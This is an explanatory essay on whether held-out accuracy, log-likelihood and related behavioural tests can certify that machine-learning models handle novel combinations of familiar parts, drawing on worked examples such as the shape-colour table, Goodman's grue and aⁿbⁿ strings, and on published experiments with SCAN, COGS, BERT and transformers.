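# Can behavioural tests certify that a model will handle new combinations of familiar parts?

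## New combinations, behavioural tests and certificates

Compositional generalisation is the ability to deal correctly with new combinations of familiar parts. A person who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean can follow the instruction "jump twice" on first hearing it. Machine-learning models, which learn from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer, need the same ability because the possible combinations soon outnumber the examples in any training set. Ten properties with ten values each give ten billion combinations. Engineers usually judge a model by its behaviour, giving it inputs and scoring its outputs against the right answers. We need a few terms from statistics to ask precisely whether such a score can guarantee correct behaviour on combinations that nobody has tried.

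### Distributions, supports and novel compositions

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible input, and its support is the set of inputs with probability above zero. An in-distribution test draws its inputs from the same distribution as the training examples, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) test draws them from a different one. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers on software that processes human language. It writes the distribution of inputs x and outputs y as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) is the probability of an input and p(y | x) is the probability of an output given that input. New combinations change p(x) but not p(y | x), because the right answer for a combination does not depend on whether it occurred in training.

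*AnyGoal* (2026), a paper on models that predict how an environment responds to actions, starts from all possible combinations of the values that each part took in training. This space contains the training support and is usually much larger. A novel composition is a combination in this space that lies outside the training support, so only the combination is new. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) adds a standard of success, under which a model must match the true output probabilities on the training support and on a strictly larger set of combinations. That larger set may exclude combinations that make no sense.

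A training set is a finite sample, so even an in-distribution test can contain combinations that are missing from the training set by chance. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) exclude such cases by definition in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They study chains of simple functions such as "sort" and "filter" and require that the training and test distributions have no chain in common, though two different chains can still compute the same function.

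New combinations also differ from new parts. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), Sethi, Zeng and colleagues trained image generators on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. The models drew the circle correctly 96.8% of the time for untried radii inside that range, and 51.5% of the time for radii outside it. A radius of 25 pixels is a new part. Sethi and colleagues test combinations of known parts, such as a known colour on a known shape, in separate experiments. If one test mixed the two, either could explain any failure. Noisy input is also different from new combinations. A translation model trained on edited text may make mistakes on messy internet posts, but those mistakes need not come from how the words combine. Hupkes and colleagues classify this case as generalisation across domains.

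### Ten shapes and ten colours

Suppose a model receives pictures of single coloured objects. There are ten shapes and ten colours, both numbered 1 to 10, and the task assigns a number to each of the 100 shape-colour pairs. Training covers only the 19 pairs with shape 1, colour 1 or both. Every shape and every colour appears in training, so the other 81 pairs are all novel compositions.

Write s for the number of the shape and c for the number of the colour. Two simple rules fit the training data perfectly, s × c and s + c − 1. Subtracting one from the other gives

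s × c − (s + c − 1) = (s − 1)(c − 1),

which is zero exactly when s or c equals 1. The rules therefore agree on all 19 training pairs and differ on all 81 others.

| Shape | Colour | In training? | s × c | s + c − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | yes | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | yes | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | no | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | no | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | no | 100 | 19 |

A model that multiplies and a model that adds give the same output on every input in the training distribution, so they are observationally equivalent on it. More examples of the same 19 pairs cannot separate them. Statisticians call the rule non-identifiable because even unlimited data from this distribution would not determine it. The rule a model learns depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training procedure settle on one of several solutions that fit equally well. *AnyGoal* makes the same point about its own setting,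 where predictors that agree on the training support may disagree on novel compositions.

Other rules also fit all 19 training pairs. One is "take the larger of the two numbers", which gives 4 for shape 3 with colour 4. Another is a lookup table that stores the 19 training answers and outputs zero for every other pair. If answers can be any whole number from 1 to 100, there are 100⁸¹, or 10¹⁶², ways to fill in the 81 untrained pairs without a training error.

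Most of those ways are arbitrary. A model can fail by memorising and never finding a rule, but it can also fail by learning the wrong rule. Both rules in the table are compositional, because each treats shape 3 in the same way next to every colour. If the designer of the task meant multiplication, a model that adds has learned a compositional rule but is wrong on every new pair. We therefore need to find out whether a trained model has learned a rule for combining parts and, if so, which one.

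### Systematicity

The older debate was only about whether networks could have such rules. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the human mind is not a connectionist network, a large web of simple units whose connection strengths change with learning. Today's neural networks descend from those networks.

Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. They contrasted it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where a learner could master any one phrase without knowing the rest. We would expect systematicity if sentences consist of shared parts and each word makes roughly the same contribution to meaning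 wherever it appears. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mental representations behind those thoughts must have shared parts as well. Symbol systems have such structure by design. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network might implement a symbol system, but argued that the symbols would then explain the systematicity.

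This challenged defenders of networks to explain how systematic abilities could arise without structured representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn used an inference to the best explanation. They inferred structured representations from people's systematic abilities, and wrote that no other explanation seemed to be available. Their argument would weaken if another were found. It also doesn't establish which rule a mind uses to combine parts, since a mind that multiplied shape and colour numbers and a mind that added them would both be systematic. That limit mattered little in 1988, but it matters for guarantees about new combinations.

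### Experiments with held-out combinations

About thirty years later, researchers turned the challenge into an experiment in which they remove chosen combinations from the training data and test the trained network on them. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a data set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", each with one correct sequence of actions. They first split the commands at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Their best recurrent network, which read each command word by word, got 99.8% of the test commands right, although none of them had occurred in training.

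Lake and Baroni then made the difference between training and test commands systematic. They trained the networks on "jump" only as a command on its own, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. The best network scored 1.2% on commands that combined "jump" with other words. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, which Lake and Baroni attributed to the fact that turning left is part of many other commands, so it occurs in many of the action sequences used in training. When they added eight "jump" combinations to the training set, the network scored 38.3% on the remaining ones, and with 32 it scored 88.4%. This gradual improvement is hard to explain if a network either has the rule or lacks it.

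Kim and Linzen (2020) used a similar design in *COGS*, with sentences closer to ordinary English. Their networks had to turn sentences into logical formulas. The word "hedgehog" appeared only as a grammatical subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and as an object in the generalisation test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Average accuracy across 21 kinds of gap between training and test was between 16% and 35%, compared with 96% to 99% on an in-distribution test. Kim and Linzen trained each type of network five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Scores barely changed between runs on the in-distribution test, but varied with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points on the new combinations. Networks with the same design, the same data and nearly the same in-distribution score therefore behaved differently outside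 the training distribution, much as the multiplying and adding models do.

These were small networks trained only on one artificial data set, so their scores are no guide to what current language models can do. The test design is still relevant, and *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) generalised it, calling the parts "atoms" and their combinations "compounds". The paper defines a good split as one that keeps the frequencies of atoms as similar as possible between training and test while making the frequencies of compounds as different as possible. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Who produced Inception?" By this standard the 10 × 10 table is a lopsided split, since shape 1 appears in ten of the 19 training pairs and every other shape appears in one, so the table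 is useful for illustrating the arithmetic but not as an example of a good benchmark.

### Behavioural evidence and evidence from internals

All these experiments yield behavioural evidence, which consists only of a model's outputs on chosen inputs. Those outputs include the probabilities that the model computes for its possible answers and any probabilities it states in words. Evidence from internals comes from the model's weights or from its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. Researchers can gather either kind of evidence through an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of an input or internal state while everything else stays fixed. For example, changing only the colour in a picture and recording the new answer is a behavioural test, while changing the activations that represent the colour gives evidence from internals.

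Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, whereas SCAN and COGS measure behaviour. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, argue that many researchers have conflated the two, and they draw a warning from animal psychology. In one classic task, an animal sees a pair of items, such as two red shapes, and has to pick out another pair that stands in the same relation, such as two blue shapes. Later work showed that some animals were responding to the amount of variety in the display without comparing relations, so their success did not show that they understood "same" and "different". Failure can also mislead. A child who has an ability may fail a test because they are distracted, and a model may fail because a later stage of processing spoils its well-structured representations.

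Inspecting a model's internals does not by itself remove the difficulty. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Kobayashi and others in which researchers could read the relevant hidden variables from a network's activations, but the network failed on out-of-distribution tasks because it did not use those variables for them.

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) defines success as the correct evaluation of every expression, of any depth, that a finite set of operations can generate. Wei points out that a compiler with hard-coded rules meets this definition perfectly while learning nothing. That is cheating if the goal is to explain learning, but ideal if the goal is correct outputs, because anyone can read the compiler's rules. A trained network doesn't come with a list of rules to read, and Wei notes that a test result cannot show whether the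 network learned a rule or a substitute that agrees with it on the test set.

### Estimate, refutation and certificate

People use test results to support claims of very different strength. An estimate describes average performance, such as a model getting about 98% of inputs from a given distribution right. A refutation shows that a general claim is false, and a single counterexample can be enough. A certificate guarantees behaviour on a whole family of inputs, including untested ones, under stated assumptions and with a stated error level.

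A model might multiply correctly on 80 of the 81 new pairs but output 15 instead of 63 for shape 7 with colour 9. If a tester picks 20 of the 81 pairs at random, the chance of missing the faulty pair is 61 in 81, or about 75%, so the most likely result is a perfect score. That score is a very good estimate of the model's accuracy, only about one percentage point too high, but a tester who used it to certify that the model multiplies correctly on every pair would be wrong. One query about shape 7 with colour 9 would have refuted the claim.

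In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe a similar imbalance in safety testing, where evaluators readily show that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it cannot. They propose statistical tests of whether the rate at which a model shows a capability is below a chosen threshold. Such a test can support a firm claim about a rate, but a model that rarely fails may still fail every time on particular inputs. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) explain why it is much easier to establish an average than to rule out such failures. Random sampling from a fixed distribution gives a valid estimate of the average whatever the model is like inside, but all of a model's errors may fall on inputs that the tester did not try.

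A tester can check all 81 new pairs, which shows whether the model handles them, provided it always gives the same answer to the same input. Ten billion combinations are too many to check, so a certificate has to rely on assumptions. Suppose the tester already knows that the model either multiplies on all 100 pairs or adds on all 100. Then one answer of 12 for shape 3 with colour 4 is enough to certify the other 80 new pairs. Without that knowledge, the same answer rules out addition only for that pair, and the model might still add wherever the shape number is above 5.

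## Accuracy: why a perfect held-out score leaves new combinations open

A held-out score is a model's accuracy on examples that come from the training distribution but took no part in training. Engineers use it more than any other test, and it is a good guide to further inputs from the same distribution. A short argument shows that it leaves novel compositions open, even when the score is perfect:

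1. A score on a distribution depends only on the model's outputs on the support of that distribution.
2. Several different models give the same outputs on the training support.
3. Those models give different outputs on novel compositions.
4. Therefore no score on the training distribution can separate them, however many examples go into it.

Premise 1 follows from what a score is. Accuracy adds up the probabilities p(x) of all inputs x on which the model's output f(x) matches the right answer y(x):

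accuracy = Σ p(x) · [f(x) = y(x)],

where the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An input with zero probability contributes nothing to the sum. In the table of ten shapes and ten colours, p(x) is zero for 81 of the 100 pairs, so all 81 outputs could change without any effect on the score. The same holds for cross-validation, in which a tester repeatedly trains on one part of the data and scores on the rest. More data make the estimate of the sum more precise, but they don't add terms to it.

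If each cell of the table holds a single digit, 10⁸¹ tables fit the 19 training answers. Each digit appears equally often in every untrained cell across those tables. Averaged over them, any model therefore gets 10% of the untrained cells right, the same as random guessing.

Nobody expects a network to learn most of those tables, but the argument needs only two models, such as the multiplying and adding ones. (If the cells hold just the last digit of each answer, the two rules agree by accident on 8 untrained pairs, such as shape 3 with colour 6, and differ on the other 73.) Rejecting the conclusion in practice means claiming that training reliably produces the right model and never its rival. A held-out score cannot support this empirical claim about training procedures, since both models would get the same score.

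### Grue, quus and the corner of a photograph

Philosophers knew this argument before anyone applied it to neural networks. In 1946 Nelson Goodman posed a riddle about the word "grue". *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a version in which "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue, so the evidence that emeralds are green fits "emeralds are grue" equally well.

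Their machine-learning example is a network that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The network might have learned to name the animal, or to name the animal when the pixel is red and the opposite animal when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training photographs perfectly. A yellow corner is a new part here, but it becomes a familiar one if the training set instead contains cats with red corners, dogs with red corners and dogs with yellow corners. The rule "answer 'dog' if the animal is a dog or the corner is yellow" then makes no training errors but fails on the one missing combination, a cat with a yellow corner.

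Goodman argued that we can't reject the odd rules just for being more complicated, because complexity depends on vocabulary. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green) would need a date to define "green". Aaronson and colleagues propose a preference for rules that depend on few features of the input, and prove that it suffices under certain conditions on the two distributions. That preference helps with the corner pixel but not with the table, where multiplication and addition both use shape and colour.

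Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains an arithmetical version of this problem. Someone has only ever added numbers below 57. The operation "quus" gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so all their past answers fit both plus and quus. Asked for 68 + 57, they say 125. A sceptic then asks why, given how they used the word "plus" before, the right answer is 125 rather than 5. A similar rule for the multiplication table is to multiply if either number is 1 and otherwise answer 5. This rule is right on all 19 training pairs and wrong on all 81 others, since 5 is prime and no two whole numbers above 1 multiply to it.

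The analogy does not extend to the sceptic's conclusion. Kripke's sceptic allows appeal to every fact about a person, including facts about their mind, and argues that none of them settles what the person meant. A trained network's weights, however, determine an output for each of the 100 pairs. Anyone can find that output by running the network, and the task's designer decides which output is right. The held-out test leaves the other 81 pairs open only because it never runs the network on them. An engineer can test more pairs or inspect the weights, but neither would persuade Kripke's sceptic.

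### Rules that agree only roughly

Real measurements contain noise, and two candidate rules may agree closely on the training distribution without agreeing exactly. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, give a version of the argument for this case. Suppose that one of two processes, P₁ or P₂, produced the data. Each turns an input into a number, and every recorded answer also contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues call the processes observationally equivalent to within ε if their root-mean-square difference over the training distribution is at most ε. Someone sees n examples and has to say which process produced them. Whatever method this person uses, the chance of a correct answer, in whichever of the two cases the method handles worse, is at most

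Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

In the proof, P₁ and P₂ each predict a list of n answers for the given inputs, and the recorded list is the true one plus noise. The best method picks whichever predicted list is nearer to the recorded one, and its success depends only on the distance between the two predicted lists relative to the noise. The root-mean-square value of that distance is at most √n · ε, which gives the bound. No other method can do better, so the bound also applies to choosing the model with the lowest training error or the best cross-validation score.

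If ε is zero, as it is for the multiplying and adding models, the ceiling is Φ(0), or one half, for every n, so no amount of data does better than a coin toss. If ε is above zero, more data raises the ceiling. With ε = 0.071 and σ = 0.5, it is 59% for 10 examples, 84% for 200 and 98% for 800. Once √n · ε is much larger than σ, the ceiling is so close to 100% that the bound is no longer a useful limit.

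Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that several of their experiments fall in that last range. Those experiments therefore do not confirm the bound, but they show that training can settle on the wrong continuation even when the data could in principle show that it is wrong. In one experiment, two copies of a small network learned to predict sin(x) for x between −π and π. One copy received x itself, and the other received sin(x) and cos(x), which makes the task almost trivial. Both had an in-distribution error of 0.3%. For x between π and 3π, the copy that received x had an error of 155.9%, while the other still had an error of 0.3%.

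In another experiment, cross-validation chose among four sets of input features for the same function. It picked the periodic features in 244 of 300 trials (81.3%) and polynomials in the other 56. Scoring the candidates on a narrow strip just outside the training range picked the periodic features every time, but this relies on evidence from outside the training distribution. The in-distribution score can even rank models in the wrong order. A network given periodic features with a 10% error in the frequency had an in-distribution error of 0.004, half that of a network given the exact features, but its out-of-distribution error was about thirty times as high.

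The researchers also used real data, training models on 1,881 planets that orbit close to their stars and testing them on 481 that orbit further out. A network that predicted the length of a planet's year had an error of 6.9% on the near planets and 79.0% on the far ones. A linear regression on the logarithms of the same inputs, which matches the form of Kepler's third law, had an error of 3.8% on the far planets. A network given the logarithms still had an error of 60.9%, so suitable inputs were not enough without a suitable type of model.

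All of these tests use values outside the training range, so they concern new parts. The bound also applies to new combinations of familiar parts, because its proof does not require the training inputs to form an interval, so they could be the 19 pairs in the table.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Whether premise 2 matters in practice depends on which models training produces. To find out, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and trained each one further on a data set called MNLI. The task is to read two sentences and say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

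On held-out MNLI examples, the 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a test set that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This works well on MNLI but fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps the copies scored from 0% to 66.2%, averaging 19%, where guessing would give 50%. Every copy scored at least 93% on examples that had the same word overlap but for which the shortcut gives the right answer.

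Any two of these copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the held-out examples on average, so they are not strictly observationally equivalent. They differed on about one example in fourteen, and the differences cancelled out in the score. The swapped sentences are not strictly new combinations, because nobody removed such sentences from MNLI. McCoy and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, both from 2018, that excluded combinations by design. Weber and others trained 50 networks to replace symbols. All of them scored above 99% in-distribution, but their scores on the most variable out-of-distribution test ranged from close to 0% to over 90%. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni trained 5,000 recurrent networks to apply lookup tables one after another. Most failed on new combinations of tables, but a small number did well. The successful few show that this type of network could represent the right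 rule and that training on this data could find it, though it rarely did.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which a misleading clue helps predict the training labels. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious ones. Because the marks predict cancer in the training data, the model with the best held-out score has to use them, and every well-trained copy will share the fault. When a procedure is underspecified, some of the best-scoring models are sound, but details such as the random seed determine whether training returns one of them.

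D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They changed only choices that did not affect the held-out score and measured performance on stress tests, each of which probes one specific behaviour. They found evidence of it in all four areas. If sound and unsound models score equally well, steering training towards the sound ones need not lower held-out accuracy.

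Juneja and others later studied the 100 copies of BERT. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports their finding that the copies that handled word overlap well and the copies that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins. Basins are regions of weight space where error is low, with higher error between them. The two groups therefore differed in their weights, although the held-out score did not show it.

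Larger models narrowed the gap without closing it. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained seven language models with up to 32 billion parameters on 128 examples of the same kind of task. The best reached 98.0% on held-out examples and 66.7% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. These were open models from 2022 and 2024 with very little task training, so we can infer little from these figures about today's strongest models. They also followed each model through training to see whether its scores on different out-of-distribution tests rose and fell together, after removing the effect of in-distribution accuracy. They found no steady pattern, and scores on two tests that moved together for one model could move in opposite directions for another. A good score on swapped sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle a different kind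 of rearrangement.

### Accuracy on the line

However, trained networks are not random picks from the 10⁸¹ tables, and those that do better on held-out data usually do better elsewhere too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined this relationship in more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern image networks. It plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its accuracy on a different distribution, with both axes on the probit scale. This scale converts an accuracy to the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. For many pairs of distributions, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

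For models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a linear fit on held-out accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the set. For satellite images from later years, such a fit explained 98.4%. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it. This is strong evidence that inductive bias is not arbitrary for such changes in the data, and it makes the held-out score a reasonable way to choose between models.

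The same study contains a clear exception. In Camelyon17, a model has to detect tumours in tissue images, and the OOD test uses images from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Aguilar and colleagues later reduced this variation by converting all images to one standard set of stain colours. To do this, they used knowledge of how laboratories stain tissue, which they could not have learned from any held-out score.

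Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can also have lower OOD accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed this on real data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, and argued that earlier studies could miss such cases because of the models they included. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to make the correlation negative.

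A line can also result from averaging. Suppose an OOD test has 900 foggy photographs and 100 novel compositions. A model that gets 95% of the foggy photographs and none of the compositions scores 85.5%, the same as a model that gets 90% and 45%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that accuracy on the line is often an artefact of pooling unlike examples in this way. Their work included chest X-rays, where some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average there was high, according to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a summary from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science.

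### Agreement on the line

Plotting the line requires OOD examples with known answers, and anyone who has those can test the model on them directly. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for answers by measuring how often two networks give the same output, which requires only inputs. Where accuracy fell on a line, agreement between pairs of networks did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Where accuracy did not, as on Camelyon17, neither did agreement. A tester can therefore fit the line to agreement, check that the fit is good and use it to predict accuracy.

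For a second re-collection of CIFAR-10, the accuracy line has slope 0.842 and intercept −0.216, and the agreement line has slope 0.857 and intercept −0.205. An in-distribution accuracy of 95% is 1.645 on the probit scale. From this, the accuracy line predicts an OOD value of 1.169, or 87.9% accuracy. The agreement line, which requires no labelled OOD examples, predicts 88.6%. On data sets where the pattern held, predictions were off by at most 2 percentage points on average.

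Baek and colleagues point out that no such method can work without assumptions, and the table shows why. Two adding models agree on all 81 untrained pairs, but if the task is multiplication, their accuracy on those pairs is zero. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that something similar happens in real networks when a misleading clue accompanies the right answer in training. The networks all use the clue, so they make the same mistakes and agree more than their accuracy would justify.

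### Rare combinations in ODP-Bench

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of such prediction methods. It covers 1,444 trained models, 29 OOD test sets and ten methods that predict a model's OOD performance without using labelled OOD data. Some of the methods use agreement, and others use the model's confidence or the spread of its outputs. Yu and colleagues scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method ranks the models correctly, 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the correct one and −1 if its ranking is exactly reversed. They counted a method as effective on a test set if it scored above 0.7.

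| Test set | What differs from training | Effective methods (of 10) | Score of the agreement method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial corruptions of the image | 9 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet-V2 | newly collected photographs | 5 | 0.996 |
| Camelyon17 | a different hospital | 2 | −0.637 |
| Waterbirds | water birds on land | 1 | 0.473 |
| CelebA | men with blond hair | 0 | 0.162 |
| CheXpert | women who are ill | 1 | −0.530 |

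The last three rows come closest to novel compositions. In CelebA, for instance, the training photographs contain many men and many people with blond hair, but few blond men. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may explain the failures, since the networks learn that blond hair goes with women and then confidently classify blond men as not blond. To check whether small group size alone caused the failures, they ran five of the methods separately on each category of another data set, in which no misleading clue was tied to the category, and the failures did not appear.

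This evidence is limited because each of the last three rows is based on 30 models, and the combinations are rare in training rather than absent. Removing those few examples would be unlikely to make prediction easier, but *ODP-Bench* did not test that. The same difficulty arises with strictly new combinations. In Kim and Linzen's COGS experiments, the runs had nearly equal in-distribution scores, so those scores could not have predicted which runs would do better on the new combinations.

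### Whether a correlation can be a certificate

Miller and colleagues also prove a theorem, the nearest thing to a certificate in this literature. It covers two classes of inputs that form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. The change of distribution multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and shifts their centres in a random direction. On the probit scale, a linear classifier's out-of-distribution accuracy is then α/γ times its in-distribution accuracy, up to an error. With a stated probability, that error stays within a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

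The theorem requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, the relationship can break down. A test on new combinations raises the same doubt even without an adversary, because the training data shape both the model and the test. The tester picks exactly the combinations that training left out.

Even where the line holds, it predicts only average accuracy, so the model could still get every photograph of one particular combination wrong. The prediction also depends on the next change of distribution resembling those used to fit the line, which the in-distribution score cannot confirm.

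Perfect held-out scores make out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy even harder to predict, because fitting a line between the two requires models with different held-out scores. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) describes networks that learn to carry out standard algorithms. On one task, every type of network scored 100% in-distribution, while OOD accuracy ranged from 69% to 88%. On another, OOD accuracy rose from around 30% to above 90% during training, after the in-distribution score was already almost perfect. The held-out score alone would have given no reason to prefer the later network to the earlier one.

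## Log-likelihood: equal loss, different behaviour on unseen prompts

Accuracy records only whether a model's top answer is right. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 scores the same as one that gives it 0.99. Log-likelihood depends on the probabilities themselves, and developers use it to train and compare language models. It can distinguish models that accuracy cannot, so we might hope it also distinguishes a model with the right rule from one with the wrong rule.

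A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token in turn, and the log-likelihood is the logarithm of that product. If a model gives the three tokens of a string probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36 and the log-likelihood is ln 0.36 = −1.02. Developers usually report the loss, which is the log-likelihood per token with the sign reversed. In this example the loss is 0.34 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Perplexity, another common score, is e raised to the power of the loss.

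### Why unseen prompts drop out of the loss

Write p for the distribution of the data and q for the model's distribution. The expected loss on a whole string x from the data has two parts:

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)].

H(p) is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. It is zero if the probabilities match for every string and positive otherwise. H(p) is the same for all models, so the model with the lowest expected loss also has the lowest KL divergence.

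We can also add up the KL divergence prompt by prompt. Let p(s) be the probability that a string from the data begins with the prompt s. Then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) · KL( p(· | s) ‖ q(· | s) ),

where the sum runs over all prompts s, including the empty one, and the last factor compares the two sets of next-token probabilities after s. A prompt that never occurs in the data has p(s) = 0. Its term is zero whatever the model writes next, so two models that differ only after such prompts have exactly the same expected loss.

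Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, give an example using strings of two binary digits, where the first digit in the data is always 1. One model always follows a first digit of 0 with another 0, and a second model never does. If both match the data after a 1, both have a KL divergence of zero from the data. The data do not define a right answer after a 0, because the probability of the second digit given the first would be zero divided by zero.

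If we write the table of shapes and colours as text, the prompt "shape 3, colour 4:" has probability zero, so the multiplying and adding models have equal log-likelihoods as well as equal accuracies.

### Strings that follow two rules

In *Position*, the starting point for later work on the question, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) spelled out what this means for language models. They accept that the mathematics was already well known. Their contribution was to connect it with abilities people value in language models and to show the effect in an experiment.

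The experiment uses strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, meaning some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. These are exactly the strings that obey two rules at once:

- the counting rule: the string has as many a's as b's;
- the order rule: no a comes after a b.

The prompt abaa breaks the order rule, so no training string begins with it. A model can still satisfy the counting rule by adding bb, which gives three of each letter. Reizinger and colleagues call it rule extrapolation when a model follows one rule after the prompt has broken another. In most tests of compositional generalisation, a model learns the parts separately and must then combine them in a new way. Here every training string follows both rules, and the test measures whether the model can apply one without the other.

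Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on every aⁿbⁿ string of up to 256 letters. They then prompted it with all 256 possible eight-letter strings of a and b. Only five of these (from aaaaaaaa to aaaabbbb) can begin a valid string, so the other 251 are out-of-distribution prompts.

The experiment compared three ways of training the network. Ordinary training used only valid strings. The other two methods added a second loss on the completions of invalid strings. In the adversarial version, the completions left the string with one more of one letter than the other, which taught the network to break the counting rule. In the "oracle" version, the completions made the counts of the two letters equal. The added loss covered only the completions, so the network never learned to produce the invalid prompts themselves.

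| Training | Loss on valid strings | Invalid prompts completed with equal numbers | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9% to 62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4% to 100% |

The losses are almost equal, but the behaviour ranges from never keeping the counting rule to keeping it most of the time. The network with the lowest loss also extrapolates best, but the KL argument does not depend on these small differences, since it proves that the completions of invalid prompts have no effect on the expected loss. The experiment shows that real networks can learn very different completions with almost the same loss.

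The first row shows how much ordinary training varies, since its networks, unlike the adversarial and oracle ones, had no extra data. Across 20 runs that differed only in the random seed, the share of prompts completed with equal numbers ranged from about a third to nearly two thirds.

The 43.7% figure is also less impressive than it looks. Reizinger and colleagues set the chance level at zero because their untrained network never followed the rule. But 69 of the 251 invalid prompts already contain four a's and four b's, so a model that always stops immediately would score 27.5%. Mészáros and colleagues later tested a linear model that did this, and it scored 27.5%.

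### Other architectures and other rules

Mészáros and colleagues repeated the test with five types of model on six artificial languages, each defined by two rules. Each prompt broke one rule, and they measured how often the completed string obeyed the other. The table gives results for three of the five types. An LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network, and Mamba is a newer design that also carries a running summary of the text. The "chance" column gives the score of a model that picks every token at random.

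| Rule tested | Rule the prompt breaks | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even number of a's | string starts with b | 50% | 86% | 59% | 45% |
| even number of a's | b's before a's | 50% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| as many a's as b's | a's before b's | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% |
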